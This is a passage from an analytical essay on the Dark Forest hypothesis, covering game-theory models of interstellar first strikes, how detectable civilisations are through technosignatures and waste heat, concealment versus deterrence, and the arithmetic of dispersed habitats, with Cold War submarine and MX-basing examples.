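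Ou also shows that Liu's two axioms are not enough to produce a Dark Forest. Two civilisations that put survival first and share a finite universe can still live in peace if any one of the following holds:

- they can verify each other's goodwill;
- someone enforces agreements between them;
- first strikes almost never succeed;
- they interact often enough for cooperation to pay.

Ou therefore adds five conditions: no higher authority, intentions that nobody can verify, the light-speed delay, the possibility of a technological explosion, and an advantage in striking first. These conditions lead more easily to silence than to preemption, which also requires that strikes usually succeed. The formal model does not use the axiom about finite matter.

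A strike can fail in this model, and the target then retaliates. But two assumptions favour the attacker. The first is that a successful strike leaves no survivors, so dispersal can matter only by lowering q. The second is that the payoff from striking is the same whether or not the other side also strikes, which means that an attacker always hits its opponent before the opponent can launch.

### What simulated civilisations do

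In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated two civilisations that try to predict each other's behaviour. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Higher technology lets a civilisation see and strike farther. At every step, a randomly chosen civilisation can attack, make itself harder to see or do nothing. A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1 points, which mostly stands for moral reluctance.

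The experiments compare two depths of reasoning. A level 1 civilisation assumes that the other acts at random. A level 2 civilisation assumes that the other reasons at level 1, and uses this assumption to work out what the other would believe and do.

In the first experiment, attacks made up about half of all actions when attacking brought a small reward, about a quarter when it had zero cost, and few when it had a cost. Kuusela and Roy conclude that selfish civilisations always create a warlike universe, but this result has little to do with fear. At zero cost, the stronger civilisation attacked on about half its turns, roughly what one would expect from an agent indifferent between attacking and doing nothing. Kuusela and Roy found that its victim was usually so weak that any benefit from preemption lay further ahead than the attacker could plan.

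In a more direct test of fear, a weak civilisation threatened to overtake a strong one. A selfish strong civilisation always attacked first at level 2, whatever it thought its neighbour believed. At level 1, a weakly universalist one attacked more often the surer it was that the neighbour would overtake it, because a neighbour acting at random might attack for no reason. At level 2, it reasoned more deeply and never attacked, because it expected a rational neighbour, which would have nothing to gain from attacking a rival it had already overtaken.

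The attacks returned when the strong civilisation thought there was a 50 per cent chance that its neighbour was selfish. When it was also fairly certain of being overtaken, it attacked in up to 23 per cent of runs, but the margin of error was almost 25 percentage points. This is weak evidence for the finding in the paper's title. It points to doubt about the neighbour's values as the cause, because reasoning about a neighbour with known values had the opposite effect.

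The design also leaves out most of what might deter an attacker. An attack on a target within range takes effect immediately and can fail only if the target is at least as strong as the attacker. If it succeeds, the target loses everything and starts again at age zero, so no dispersed settlement can survive to strike back. The civilisations know each other's locations, cannot communicate, and never retaliate for its own sake.

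Ou's two simulations include failed strikes, return strikes and light-speed delays. In the first, a hundred civilisations have fixed positions, and new ones copy the strategies of survivors. Every strike may also reveal the attacker to everyone else. When one civilisation in ten was hostile and 70 per cent of strikes succeeded, striking fell to 2 per cent or less in all twelve runs, even though the formula makes it risk-dominant under those conditions. Detection was rarely mutual, so a civilisation that struck whatever it found mostly killed others that had not yet found it, and it put itself in danger when a strike failed or revealed it. Striking survived only when three in ten civilisations were hostile, 95 per cent of strikes succeeded and nobody else could see them. Even then, most non-hostile civilisations adopted it in only four of the twelve runs.

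In the second simulation, civilisations grow, learn from the strikes they observe and calculate whether to attack. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68 per cent of the neighbours they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. Removing every hostile civilisation changed the overall strike rate only from 36 to 37 per cent. Raising the loss from making a strike a hundredfold, to a twentieth of the loss from extinction, reduced the rate to 1 per cent. When capabilities were equal and unchanging, no civilisation struck first.

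These results do not fit the Hobbesian trap well. Civilisations of equal strength have the most reason to fear each other, but they hardly ever fought. The strong attacked the weak because doing so took little effort and the weak could rarely hit back. Sudden growth gave the strong a further motive. Neither simulation lets a civilisation move or form alliances, and a successful strike destroys the whole target, so the weak could not protect themselves by dispersing.

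Kwan Hong Tan's two preprints of September 2026, which Dam describes, address the same question. In *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian game*, a civilisation that has detected another strikes when its belief μ reaches a threshold of C/D. The first section's inequality has the same form if reprisal and gain are left out, with an attacker striking when h is above C/L. If C is a hundredth of D, a 1 per cent suspicion is enough. The result depends heavily on whether C includes the danger of retaliation. Tan leaves out third parties and treats an effective first strike as a necessary part of any Dark Forest. In a formula like this, dispersal would matter mainly by raising C, because an effective strike would take more resources.

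Tan's other preprint, *When does a Dark Forest emerge?*, simulates a galaxy that civilisations enter and leave. An attacker expects the target to retaliate if the strike fails, and nearby observers become more hostile after any attack. Tan finds that a Dark Forest develops only under some conditions. Dam notes that the attacker considers only its target when deciding whether to strike. Ignoring the hostility it will arouse in witnesses makes striking look safer than it is. A dispersed target could deter this attacker only by making the strike more likely to fail.

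### When any of many civilisations could strike

With more than two civilisations, one frightened attacker may be enough for a strike. Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau examine this in *Game theory narratives of the Three-Body trilogy* (2026), which Dam also covers, using the volunteer's dilemma. In this game, everyone wants a job done but would rather someone else took on the burden. Here the job is to destroy a planet that several civilisations have discovered.

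Let v be what each civilisation gains if anybody destroys the planet, and c what a civilisation loses by striking. In the symmetric equilibrium, every civilisation strikes with the same probability, and each is indifferent between striking and waiting because the chance that nobody else strikes equals c/v. The results below assume that c is a tenth of v.

| Civilisations that could strike | Chance that a given one strikes | Chance that at least one strikes |
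|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

As the number of neighbours grows, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v. Even if almost every civilisation in a crowded galaxy holds back, the target's planet will probably still be destroyed, so knowing that most of its neighbours are patient gives the target little reassurance.

This doesn't show that suspicion causes the attack, because the model assumes that every civilisation wants the planet destroyed. The attack is also anonymous, so the attacker need not fear retaliation. If a chance of discovery raised c to four fifths of v, the limit would fall from 0.9 to 0.2, and if c exceeded v nobody would strike. Several of the other games that Navarro and Pereau take from the trilogy assume that exposure brings destruction, so even a dispersed civilisation can't survive it. In their deterrence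 game, though, the threat to retaliate by exposing both sides' positions still works.

### Could peaceful civilisations recognise each other?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd disputed the idea that uncertainty alone drives peaceful states to war. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), he argued that states which want only security can usually recognise one another and so need not fight. A state gives evidence of its aims through its ideology, its treatment of minorities and weaker neighbours, and its arms policy. Outsiders can also follow a democracy's political debates. On this view, wars come mainly from states that want more than security.

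Most of this evidence would be hard to gather from another star. Astronomers might detect a civilisation's energy use or its starships, but they could infer little about its intentions from these, since a fast ship is also a weapon. They might learn more by intercepting centuries of broadcasts, which would show aliens using their language in context. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis would reply that watching aliens is not the same as interacting with them. Kuusela and Roy think a simple message such as "I am not a threat" might get through even if full translation is impossible. The receiver would still have to decide whether to believe it.

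A costly signal lets a civilisation show goodwill without already being trusted. Ou requires that a peaceful sender lose no more by sending the signal than the other side's trust is worth, and that a hostile sender lose at least that much. If trust is worth 10, an action that would lose a peaceful civilisation 4 and a hostile one 15 shows goodwill. If the hostile one would lose only 8, both will take the action, so it doesn't distinguish them. Ou suggests disarming, giving away resources or disclosing technology. Disarmament is difficult to verify from light years away, but a receiver could test a disclosed technology for itself. Disclosure would strengthen the receiver, which should worry a sender more if it plans to attack. A peaceful sender would still risk arming an enemy.

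Even perfect recognition is limited, because a signal describes the sender only at the time it was sent. Ou's π combines the chance that a civilisation is hostile now with the chance that it will become a lethal threat before anyone can check again. If these are 0.1 and 0.05, π is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.145. When strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time, the threshold above which war is the only equilibrium is 0.1, so war is the only equilibrium here. Proof of present goodwill reduces π to 0.05 and makes peace possible, though striking is still risk-dominant. The remaining 0.05 may be too high because, as Ou concedes, it counts every civilisation that becomes able to destroy its neighbour as willing to do so.

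Two civilisations might also build trust by leaving each other alone for a long time. Suppose one round of contact takes 400 years. In each round, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a surprise strike is worth 12 to the attacker, and continuing war is worth 2 to each side. By Ou's formula for repeated games, the threat of permanent war keeps the peace if neither side discounts the future by more than about 0.4 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, the immediate gain from a strike outweighs the later losses from war. The threat works only if the victim can keep fighting after the first strike, so this trust also depends on a second-strike capability.

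Recognition also requires civilisations to be visible. A civilisation that hides successfully gives its neighbours no evidence of its goodwill.

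## Can a civilisation hide, and does hiding weaken deterrence?

A civilisation can try to hide that it exists, where its people live, where its weapons are, or how strong it is. Hiding its existence prevents attack for as long as nobody notices it. Once an attacker has noticed it, hidden settlements and weapons lower p, the chance of disarming it. Hiding its strength can weaken deterrence, because an attacker that underestimates the civilisation may expect no reprisal and strike when it should not.

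| Secret | What gives it away | How to keep it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the civilisation exists | Radio signals, gases in an atmosphere, waste heat | Stay quiet and use little energy | Radar, contact with others, growth |
| Where its people live | Heat and light from each settlement | Spread out and keep moving | Slow communication, less efficient use of energy |
| Where its weapons are | Engines, and heat from anything switched on | Keep them cold and silent | Little maintenance, outdated information, a slow response |
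| How strong it is | The total heat it gives off | Store energy and keep reserves dormant | Whatever else the energy could have done |

### Radio signals

A technosignature is any sign of technology that can be detected from far away. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculated how far away astronomers could detect a copy of present-day Earth with existing and planned instruments.

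| Sign of technology | Greatest range in light years |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, which astronomers use to study asteroids | 12,000 |
| NASA's Deep Space Network, which sends commands to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mostly from burning fuel | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

The radar signals are strong enough to detect at 12,000 light years, but they have been travelling for only a few decades, and they reveal Earth only to someone in the path of the beam. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, found that the Deep Space Network's beams had covered about 15 per cent of the sky in 20 years, mostly along the plane in which the planets orbit. An observer who listened while Earth and Mars were aligned from its position would have had a 77 per cent chance of catching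 a transmission, about 400,000 times the chance for a random observer at a random time. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) concludes that a search is unlikely to pick up another civilisation's accidental signals and will probably succeed only if somebody is sending an obvious beacon. Narrow beams therefore hide a civilisation fairly well from a casual listener, but less well from one who has already mapped its planets.

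The figure of 65 light years is probably too low. Sheikh and colleagues give the network an effective power of 965 million watts, which is the power a transmitter radiating equally in all directions would need to look as bright as the beam. The antenna figures that Fan and colleagues use imply about 420 billion watts, even for a weaker transmitter. Range grows with the square root of effective power, and the corrected range is about 1,700 light years for a signal at nearly a single frequency. Fan and colleagues get only about 23 light years because they assume a signal spread over more frequencies and a less sensitive telescope. Range also grows in proportion to the width of the listener's dish, so a civilisation can't tell from its own transmissions how far away somebody might hear it.

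Estimates for airport radar differ too. The Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025) reports preliminary results suggesting that the world's airports together emit a signal detectable from 200 light years away. Sheikh and colleagues rank such radars below the Deep Space Network in detectability.

Other transmissions are becoming harder to recognise. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011) calculated that a large radio telescope at the nearest star system could not detect Earth's television broadcasts, and noted that newer radars, which hop between frequencies, are even harder to detect. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (Garrett, 2026) describes a shift from a few powerful transmitters to vast numbers of weak ones, which would blend into faint noise from a distance. Growth in energy use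 could cancel this advantage. With about 1,000 hours of observation, the planned Square Kilometre Array could detect a civilisation some 330 light years away that used a thousand times as much energy as humanity and leaked radio in proportion.

*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) looked for artificial signals from nearby stars and found no convincing transmitter. The search would have missed Earth, because the weakest signal it could detect from a typical star was about a million times stronger than Earth's leakage.

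A civilisation loses nothing by not sending beacons, and it has reasons other than hiding to use cables and weak digital signals. Radar is harder to give up because it guides aircraft and tracks asteroids. Seth Shostak told Andrews that nobody has given "the slightest thought" to turning it off.

### Signs of life and industry

Life on a planet may be detectable long before anyone there can decide to hide. A distant observer with a good enough telescope could have detected life on Earth before humans existed. *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)* (Arney, Parenteau and colleagues, 2026) describes what a NASA telescope planned for the 2040s might have seen on Earth at different times. Between 4 and 2.5 billion years ago, microbes probably filled the air with methane. For much of the next two billion years, ozone may have been the only detectable sign of life. Today the air contains both oxygen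 and methane. Chemical reactions that begin with ozone destroy methane in about ten years, so something must keep replacing it.

Life is much easier to detect than technology. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025) examines ten possible versions of Earth 1,000 years from now. A planned telescope might detect industrial gases in up to eight of them. In the other two, Earth's atmosphere is the same as it was before agriculture, although a more ambitious telescope using the Sun's gravity as a lens might still see large structures on the surface. A civilisation that cleans up its industry could therefore make its planet look as if it had life but no technology. This would help against an attacker that waits for signs of technology, but not against one that destroys every planet with life in case it produces a rival.

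Astronomers can detect a planet by the slight dimming when it passes in front of its star. Kipping and Teachey (2016), in *A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets*, calculate that a laser with a peak power of 30 million watts could hide Earth from a survey like that of NASA's Kepler telescope by replacing the missing light for about ten hours a year. Hiding the planet at every wavelength would take 250 million watts, but hiding only the signs of life would take about 160,000. The power is modest, but the laser has to be aimed at each observer separately, so its owner must know where they are. It also does not hide the planet from telescopes that photograph it directly.

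### Waste heat

The energy a civilisation uses is harder to hide. Lights, engines and computers turn energy into heat, and a civilisation that did not release this heat as fast as it took in energy would keep getting hotter. Storing energy only delays the release. In *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared*, Wright, Zackrisson and Lisse (2019) reject the idea that advanced technology would be too efficient to give off heat. Computers now need far less energy for each calculation than they did in the 1960s, but together they use much more energy and so give off more heat.

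A civilisation can release the heat at a lower temperature, but it then needs larger radiators. The power a surface radiates is proportional to its area and to the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the temperature takes 16 times the area. The lower temperature moves the glow to longer wavelengths without reducing the total power. If a civilisation uses 1 per cent of a Sun-like star's light and releases the heat at about room temperature, the star dims by 1 per cent in visible light. But by the formula of Wright and colleagues, it becomes about 70 times brighter at long infrared wavelengths.

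Dust also glows in the infrared, which complicates the search. One project selected seven candidates from about 5 million stars, but according to *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), dusty galaxies far behind the stars are common enough to explain all seven. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, found no waste heat from technology in 129 nearby galaxies. In quiet galaxies, their method could detect a civilisation that used as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight. They also describe an earlier search of about three million galaxies, which found none wrapped in screens only slightly warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills all space. A galaxy-spanning civilisation would therefore have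 stood out even if it released its waste heat at almost the lowest temperature physics allows.

Dispersal can hide where a civilisation's people live without hiding that they exist or roughly how much energy they use. If a civilisation divides a star's output among a million habitats, each is a million times fainter than the whole. Detection range is proportional to the square root of brightness, so a telescope that could detect the whole from 1,000 light years away could detect a single habitat only within one light year. Habitats around one star would still blur together into a single source. If they were scattered over many light years, a neighbour in the same galaxy would have to find them one at a time, but an astronomer in another galaxy could still measure their combined heat, which dispersal does not reduce.

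Wright and colleagues allow one partial exception. A civilisation could beam some of its energy away, but thermodynamics limits how much heat it could shed this way, and anyone in the beam's path would see the beam.

Dormant reserves are easier to hide because they use almost no energy. A sphere 100 metres in radius that used one kilowatt in deep space would settle at about 19 degrees above absolute zero. In the Kuiper Belt, the same sphere would absorb up to 27 kilowatts of sunlight, so the extra kilowatt would add little to the heat it gives off. A dormant reserve can't do much maintenance or observe its enemies closely, and it has to wake up before it can act. But it lets a civilisation be stronger than it appears from its heat. Appearing stronger than it is would be harder, because the civilisation would have to use the extra energy.

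### When the attacker hides

Attackers want to hide their launches and their projectiles in flight, but starship engines are conspicuous. *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) cites an estimate that someone 300 light years away could see the light from a nuclear-powered ship. Pushing a projectile with a beam from home avoids the bright exhaust, but some of the beam spills past the projectile. In *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails* (2026), Guillochon and Loeb calculate that about 5 per cent would leak in one design, and that a new NASA telescope could detect the flash from anywhere in the galaxy if the beam pointed at the telescope.

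The beam that pushes a weapon towards a planet may not alert its victims, because the attacker aims at where the planet will be when the projectile arrives, and the light gets there earlier. From 200 light years away, a projectile at 0.99 of light speed arrives two years after the light. A star drifting sideways at 20 km/s moves about 8 AU in that time, while the light leaking from a design with mirrors 40 metres wide would have spread over only about a third of an AU, so most of it would pass ahead of the planet. Sensors scattered far from the planet would have a better chance of seeing the light.

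A very fast projectile cannot stay cold inside a galaxy. At 0.9 of light speed, in gas with one atom per cubic centimetre, each square metre of its front receives about 120 kilowatts, nearly 90 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. If the front absorbs and re-emits all of this, it reaches about 1,200 kelvin. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (2020) considers the same kind of heating for slower craft entering the solar system. The defenders in the earlier example needed to see the projectile at 137 AU. At that distance, a projectile with a front of one square metre would be only about as bright as the faintest objects in the Hubble telescope's deepest images, even though its motion concentrates its light forwards. Those images took days of exposure, and the defenders would have about two hours, so they would need much larger telescopes.

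Radar could help detect a craft approaching at near light speed, which returns a far stronger echo than one moving away, according to *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (2017). *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) says that such a craft would also scatter the cosmic microwave background, which might reveal it. A darkened asteroid falling slowly from the Kuiper Belt would produce none of these signs. A fast projectile could stay much colder between galaxies, where gas is perhaps a million times thinner than within them.

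Neighbours also can't tell why a civilisation is hiding its weapons. A fleet that nobody can find may be waiting to retaliate or preparing to strike first. Concealment makes a defender safer, but it may also raise the value of h that its neighbours assign to it.

### Why a secret reserve does not deter

A threat of punishment deters only those who know about it. Suppose a civilisation has a hidden reserve that lowers an attacker's chance of disarming that civilisation to 0.2, but the attacker doesn't know about the reserve and believes the chance is 0.99. With a = 0.5 and w = 0.05, as in the first section, the attacker thinks the risk of reprisal is about 0.055, when it is actually 0.43. If the attacker puts h at 0.2 and C equals G, it will strike, although it would have held back had it known the true risk. The reserve may still survive and be used to retaliate after the attack.

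In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a retaliatory launch if its leaders were dead, and kept it secret from the United States. Perimeter therefore could not deter the Americans, but it may still have made war less likely, because Soviet leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch in a hurry at the first report of an attack. A hidden reserve could similarly make a civilisation less hasty, since it would have less to lose by waiting.

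A civilisation is safest if it reveals that it has a retaliatory reserve but hides where the reserve is. Distance makes this difficult. If an attacker 200 light years away launches as soon as it notices the civilisation, an announcement sent after that arrives too late. Evidence of the reserve has to reach the attacker no later than the light that reveals the civilisation. It must therefore be sent in advance, and it may alert neighbours who would otherwise never have noticed the civilisation.

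A civilisation that can keep its existence secret has good reason to stay silent, but one whose waste heat is already visible to its neighbours loses much less by announcing itself. Earth is somewhere in between. Its oxygen shows that it has life, but an announcement would also reveal to distant observers that it has technology.

### Can strangers believe the claim?

A plain announcement proves nothing, since a bluffer could make it too, and a stranger might not understand it. A civilisation might do better to demonstrate its reach by placing transmitters in interstellar space and having them send simple pulses in a coordinated sequence. Observers could see, without translating anything, that one owner had equipment in many unexpected places. Each transmitter would give away its position, but it could move before a weapon arrived.

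Signals from transmitters far from home would prove that the sender can keep equipment there, but not that the equipment is armed. Small transmitters might also be much easier to build than a retaliatory force. Accelerating a ship to high speed would be more convincing, since such a ship is itself a weapon. But it would also frighten a neighbour that had not felt threatened before, because a civilisation can make its threat more believable only by making itself look more dangerous.

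Human leaders have often bluffed about their weapons, sometimes making one danger worse while perhaps deterring another. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. American satellites later showed that it had very few, but by then the boasts had helped to justify a large American build-up. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators after his capture that he had wanted Iran to believe Iraq might still have banned weapons. The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 because it believed the same thing.

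Claims about hidden reserves would be harder to check between stars, so an attacker would find it harder to expose a bluff or believe an honest claim. Its decision would depend mostly on how common it thinks hidden reserves are. Suppose half of all civilisations have the reserve in the earlier example and half have none. An attacker that can't tell them apart faces an average risk of reprisal of about 0.24, so one that puts h at 0.2 should attack neither kind. This holds as long as it thinks at least two in five have a reserve. Civilisations with reserves then protect those without, which don't need to bluff. But if too many rely on this protection instead of keeping a reserve, reserves become rare and all of them lose it.

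### Missile submarines and better sensors

On Earth, missile submarines come closest to being a known reserve in an unknown place. The first American boat to carry long-range nuclear missiles on patrol, the *George Washington*, sailed with sixteen in November 1960. An enemy could target bomber bases years in advance but had to find a submarine before aiming at it. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea at all times since 1969. It is public knowledge that Britain has four, but only a few people know where the one on patrol is.

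Governments sometimes give up this concealment briefly to send a message. In July 2023 an American missile submarine docked at Busan, the first such visit to South Korea in about four decades. It was visible in port, then hidden again once it left.

Submarines also show that hiding makes a force harder to command. Seawater blocks most radio waves, so submarines receive orders slowly and rarely transmit. This makes it harder to meet Wohlstetter's requirement that a retaliatory force be able to receive the order to fire. *Colder Wars* compares its silent avenging fleets to submarines, and those fleets would face the same problem over much greater distances. Hiding can also fail without the hider noticing. For much of the Cold War, the United States tracked noisy Soviet submarines with networks of underwater microphones, and the Soviet navy took years to understand how exposed its boats were.

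Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that concealment is becoming less reliable because sensors are more varied, observation is almost continuous, images are sharper and data is transmitted faster. Mobile missiles on land are most at risk because satellites and drones can watch the roads and bases they use. Lieber and Press concluded that states with small arsenals have particular reason to worry, and that deep cuts in nuclear weapons could make a disarming strike more tempting.

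AI could speed this up. It might combine weak clues from sonar, satellites and drones that human analysts would not connect, or learn the habits of missile crews well enough to predict where they will go. But Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would still have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, without having tried such an operation before. Defenders can also use AI to design decoys, confuse sensors and vary their patrols.

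Both sides could be right about different countries. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of finding any given submarine has the same chance of finding a country's whole deployed force if that country keeps only one boat at sea. If the country keeps ten at sea, the chance of finding them all falls to about 35 per cent, provided that each search succeeds or fails independently. The searches might no longer be independent if a breakthrough in sensing exposed every boat at once, and the larger force would then be little safer than the smaller one.

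Space offers less cover than the sea because it is transparent and a telescope can observe the same patch of sky for centuries. But an attacker that detects a submarine learns where it is now and can strike within minutes or hours, while one that detects a reserve between the stars still faces the targeting lag. Better sensors do not shorten that lag, so they mainly endanger reserves that stay on predictable courses.

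## What it takes to leave no survivors

An attacker that fears reprisal has to destroy every settlement, including those that are hard to find, and this gets harder very quickly as the number of settlements grows. Suppose a civilisation lives in N separate habitats, and the attacker finds and destroys each one with probability q. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them are destroyed is q^N. In the middle two columns of the table, q is 0.99.

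| Habitats | Chance of destroying all of them | Survivors to expect | Largest miss rate that allows a 95% chance of total success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 1 in 195 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10 | 1 in 19,500 |
| 1 billion | effectively zero | 10 million | 1 in 19.5 billion |

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 1,000 habitats, an attacker needs about a 99.995 per cent chance of destroying each one. It can achieve this by firing more than once. If weapons fail one time in a hundred and the failures are unrelated, two shots at each habitat cut the miss rate to one in 10,000, and the chance of destroying all 1,000 rises to 90 per cent. Three shots raise it to 99.9 per cent. Six shots at each habitat would give the same chance against a billion habitats. A large number of habitats is therefore weak protection if the attacker can see and hit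 them all.

Extra weapons don't help an attacker destroy a habitat it has never found. If its survey misses one habitat in a hundred, q cannot rise above 0.99 however many weapons it sends, and ten of the 1,000 will probably survive. The formula favours the defender mainly when the attacker misses habitats because of poor information, so a dispersed civilisation needs to move or hide its habitats as well as have many of them.

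### Habitats that share a fate

Habitats may share a weakness that an attacker can use. If 1,000 habitats travel in ten convoys, and finding one member of a convoy reveals the rest, the attacker in effect has ten targets. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each convoy, it has about a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone.

A captured map would be worse for the defenders. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the attacker has a complete list of positions and planned courses, which would let it destroy every habitat. Without the list, it destroys each with a probability of about 0.989. Each habitat's overall chance of being destroyed is still 0.99, but the chance that all 1,000 are destroyed is now about 0.1, more than 2,000 times what it would be if their fates were independent.

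Habitats light years apart can also share a flaw. In the late 1970s, American planners considered building one "common" missile for both submarines and shelters on land. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, warned that an unexpected fault in such a missile would put both forces at risk. Habitats built to one design or running the same software would have a similar weakness. So would habitats that rely on one another for spare parts, since some that survived the attack would fail later without their suppliers.

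Correlation between the weapons' results makes extreme outcomes more likely, including an attack that fails almost completely because all the weapons share a fault. It doesn't increase the number of habitats an attacker can expect to destroy, but it helps an attacker that needs total success, because leaving ten scattered survivors is as much of a failure as leaving a thousand.

A defender can respond by varying its designs, suppliers and courses, and by ensuring that no habitat holds a full map. If each habitat knows the positions of only a few others, an attacker has to find the rest by capturing one habitat after another. This search tends to die out if each capture leads, on average, to less than one new capture. But habitats that know so little about each other would struggle to trade or organise a common defence.

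### Ending retaliation without killing everyone

In the inequality from the first section, p is the chance that a strike ends the target's ability to retaliate, which can be far higher than the chance that it kills everyone. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 habitats are armed, that the attacker knows which they are, and that at least three of them must survive to inflict unacceptable damage. If q is 0.9, the attacker has practically no chance of destroying all 1,000 habitats and only a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20 armed ones, but a 68 per cent chance of leaving fewer than three of those 20.

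Korhonen's formula allows for this, since the attacker has to identify only the victim's "essential centers of gravity". The defender can respond by spreading its weapons as widely as its people. With 200 armed habitats instead of 20, the chance that fewer than three survive falls to about one in five million. But more groups could then start a war, and the neighbours would have more to fear.

An attacker might also target the people and equipment that give the orders. "A missile force that physically survives an attack is of no use" unless the means of commanding it also survive, according to the chapter *Command, Control, and Communications* in *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. Nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere were a particular worry because just one could create electric fields of up to 50,000 volts per metre over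 large regions of the United States, damaging communications equipment at many distant sites at once.

The chapter concluded that no single communication link could be guaranteed to survive. It recommended several links that would fail in different ways, with a means of replacing some of them afterwards. But an order to launch a prearranged attack can be very short. Twenty bits can distinguish more than a million messages, so a slow transmitter is enough.

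Orders sent between stars take years to arrive, so armed habitats would probably need standing permission to retaliate. An attacker could not then prevent retaliation by destroying a few command posts, but the civilisation would have little control over a commander who mistook an accident for an attack.

### How quickly survivors recover

Disarming a civilisation may be only a temporary success. Korhonen gives the example of 5,000 survivors whose numbers grow by 1 per cent a year, and says they would repopulate the Earth to seven billion in little more than 700 years. The arithmetic is out by a factor of two. The time required is

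years = ln(final population ÷ initial population) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth from 5,000 to seven billion is a 1.4-million-fold increase, which takes about 1,420 years at 1 per cent. Korhonen's figure fits growth of 2 per cent.

| Yearly growth | Years from 5,000 people to 7 billion |
|---|---|
| 2% | 715 |
| 1% | 1,420 |
| 0.1% | 14,200 |
| 0.04% | 35,400 |

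Population growth of 1 per cent a year, which Korhonen calls mediocre by historical standards, is mediocre only compared with recent history. Between the beginnings of farming and 1700, the human population grew by an average of roughly 0.04 per cent a year. Growth has exceeded 2 per cent only briefly, around the 1960s. Survivors might manage the modern rate if they kept their medicine and machines, but otherwise they might need tens of thousands of years to recover, which is also Korhonen's guess for a people bombed back to the Stone Age.

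A strike may therefore give the attacker more time than Korhonen suggests. The argument mostly still holds after this correction, though, because a civilisation doesn't need seven billion people to be dangerous. At 1 per cent a year, 5,000 people become a million in about 530 years. An attacker 200 light years away would not see that anyone was left until 200 years after the impact, and a second strike would take about another 200 to arrive. By then there would be about 268,000 survivors, who would have had four centuries to move. Korhonen accepts that they might never manage to retaliate. Small groups cut off from each other could also die out without another attack.

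The attacker could prevent a recovery by occupying the system for a long time, perhaps with automated sentinels that kill survivors as they appear. Korhonen objects that this would make the attack much more complex and require far more resources. The sentinels would need to work for thousands of years and beat an enemy that had already survived the main strike.

The same growth works against the attacker before the first strike. If the number of settlements grows by 1 per cent a year, it increases more than fiftyfold during a targeting lag of 400 years. An attacker that sent one weapon for each settlement it saw would have less than a fiftieth of the weapons it needed when they arrived. It has to guess how many settlements there will be and send weapons for those that don't exist yet.

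### What another target costs each side

Whether dispersal pays depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what the attacker must spend to deal with one more target with what the defender spends to add it:

ratio = (cost of finding the target + shots needed × cost of a shot) ÷ cost of adding the target.

A defender can keep adding targets for less than the attacker spends on removing them if the ratio of the attacker's cost per target to the defender's is above 1. If the ratio is below 1, an equally rich attacker can keep up. In Wohlstetter's example of bombers and missiles, the ratio was only about a tenth.

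In 1979 the United States kept its land-based missiles in about a thousand silos at known positions, and officials expected that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy more than 90 per cent of them. That June President Carter announced full-scale development of a new missile, the MX, and in September he announced a plan to hide the missiles among concrete shelters. The plan came to involve 200 missiles and some 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would move in secret among its own 23 shelters. The shelters would stand far enough apart that one warhead could destroy only one of them. Soviet planners would be able to see every shelter, but they wouldn't know which 200 held missiles.

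Soule and Davison assumed that 85 per cent of Soviet warheads would work. If every working warhead destroyed its shelter and the failures were independent, an attack on all 4,600 shelters would have had these results:

| Warheads per shelter | Warheads used | MX missiles expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 | 30 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 9,200 | 4.5 | 0.01 |
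| 3 | 13,800 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 18,400 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 23,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

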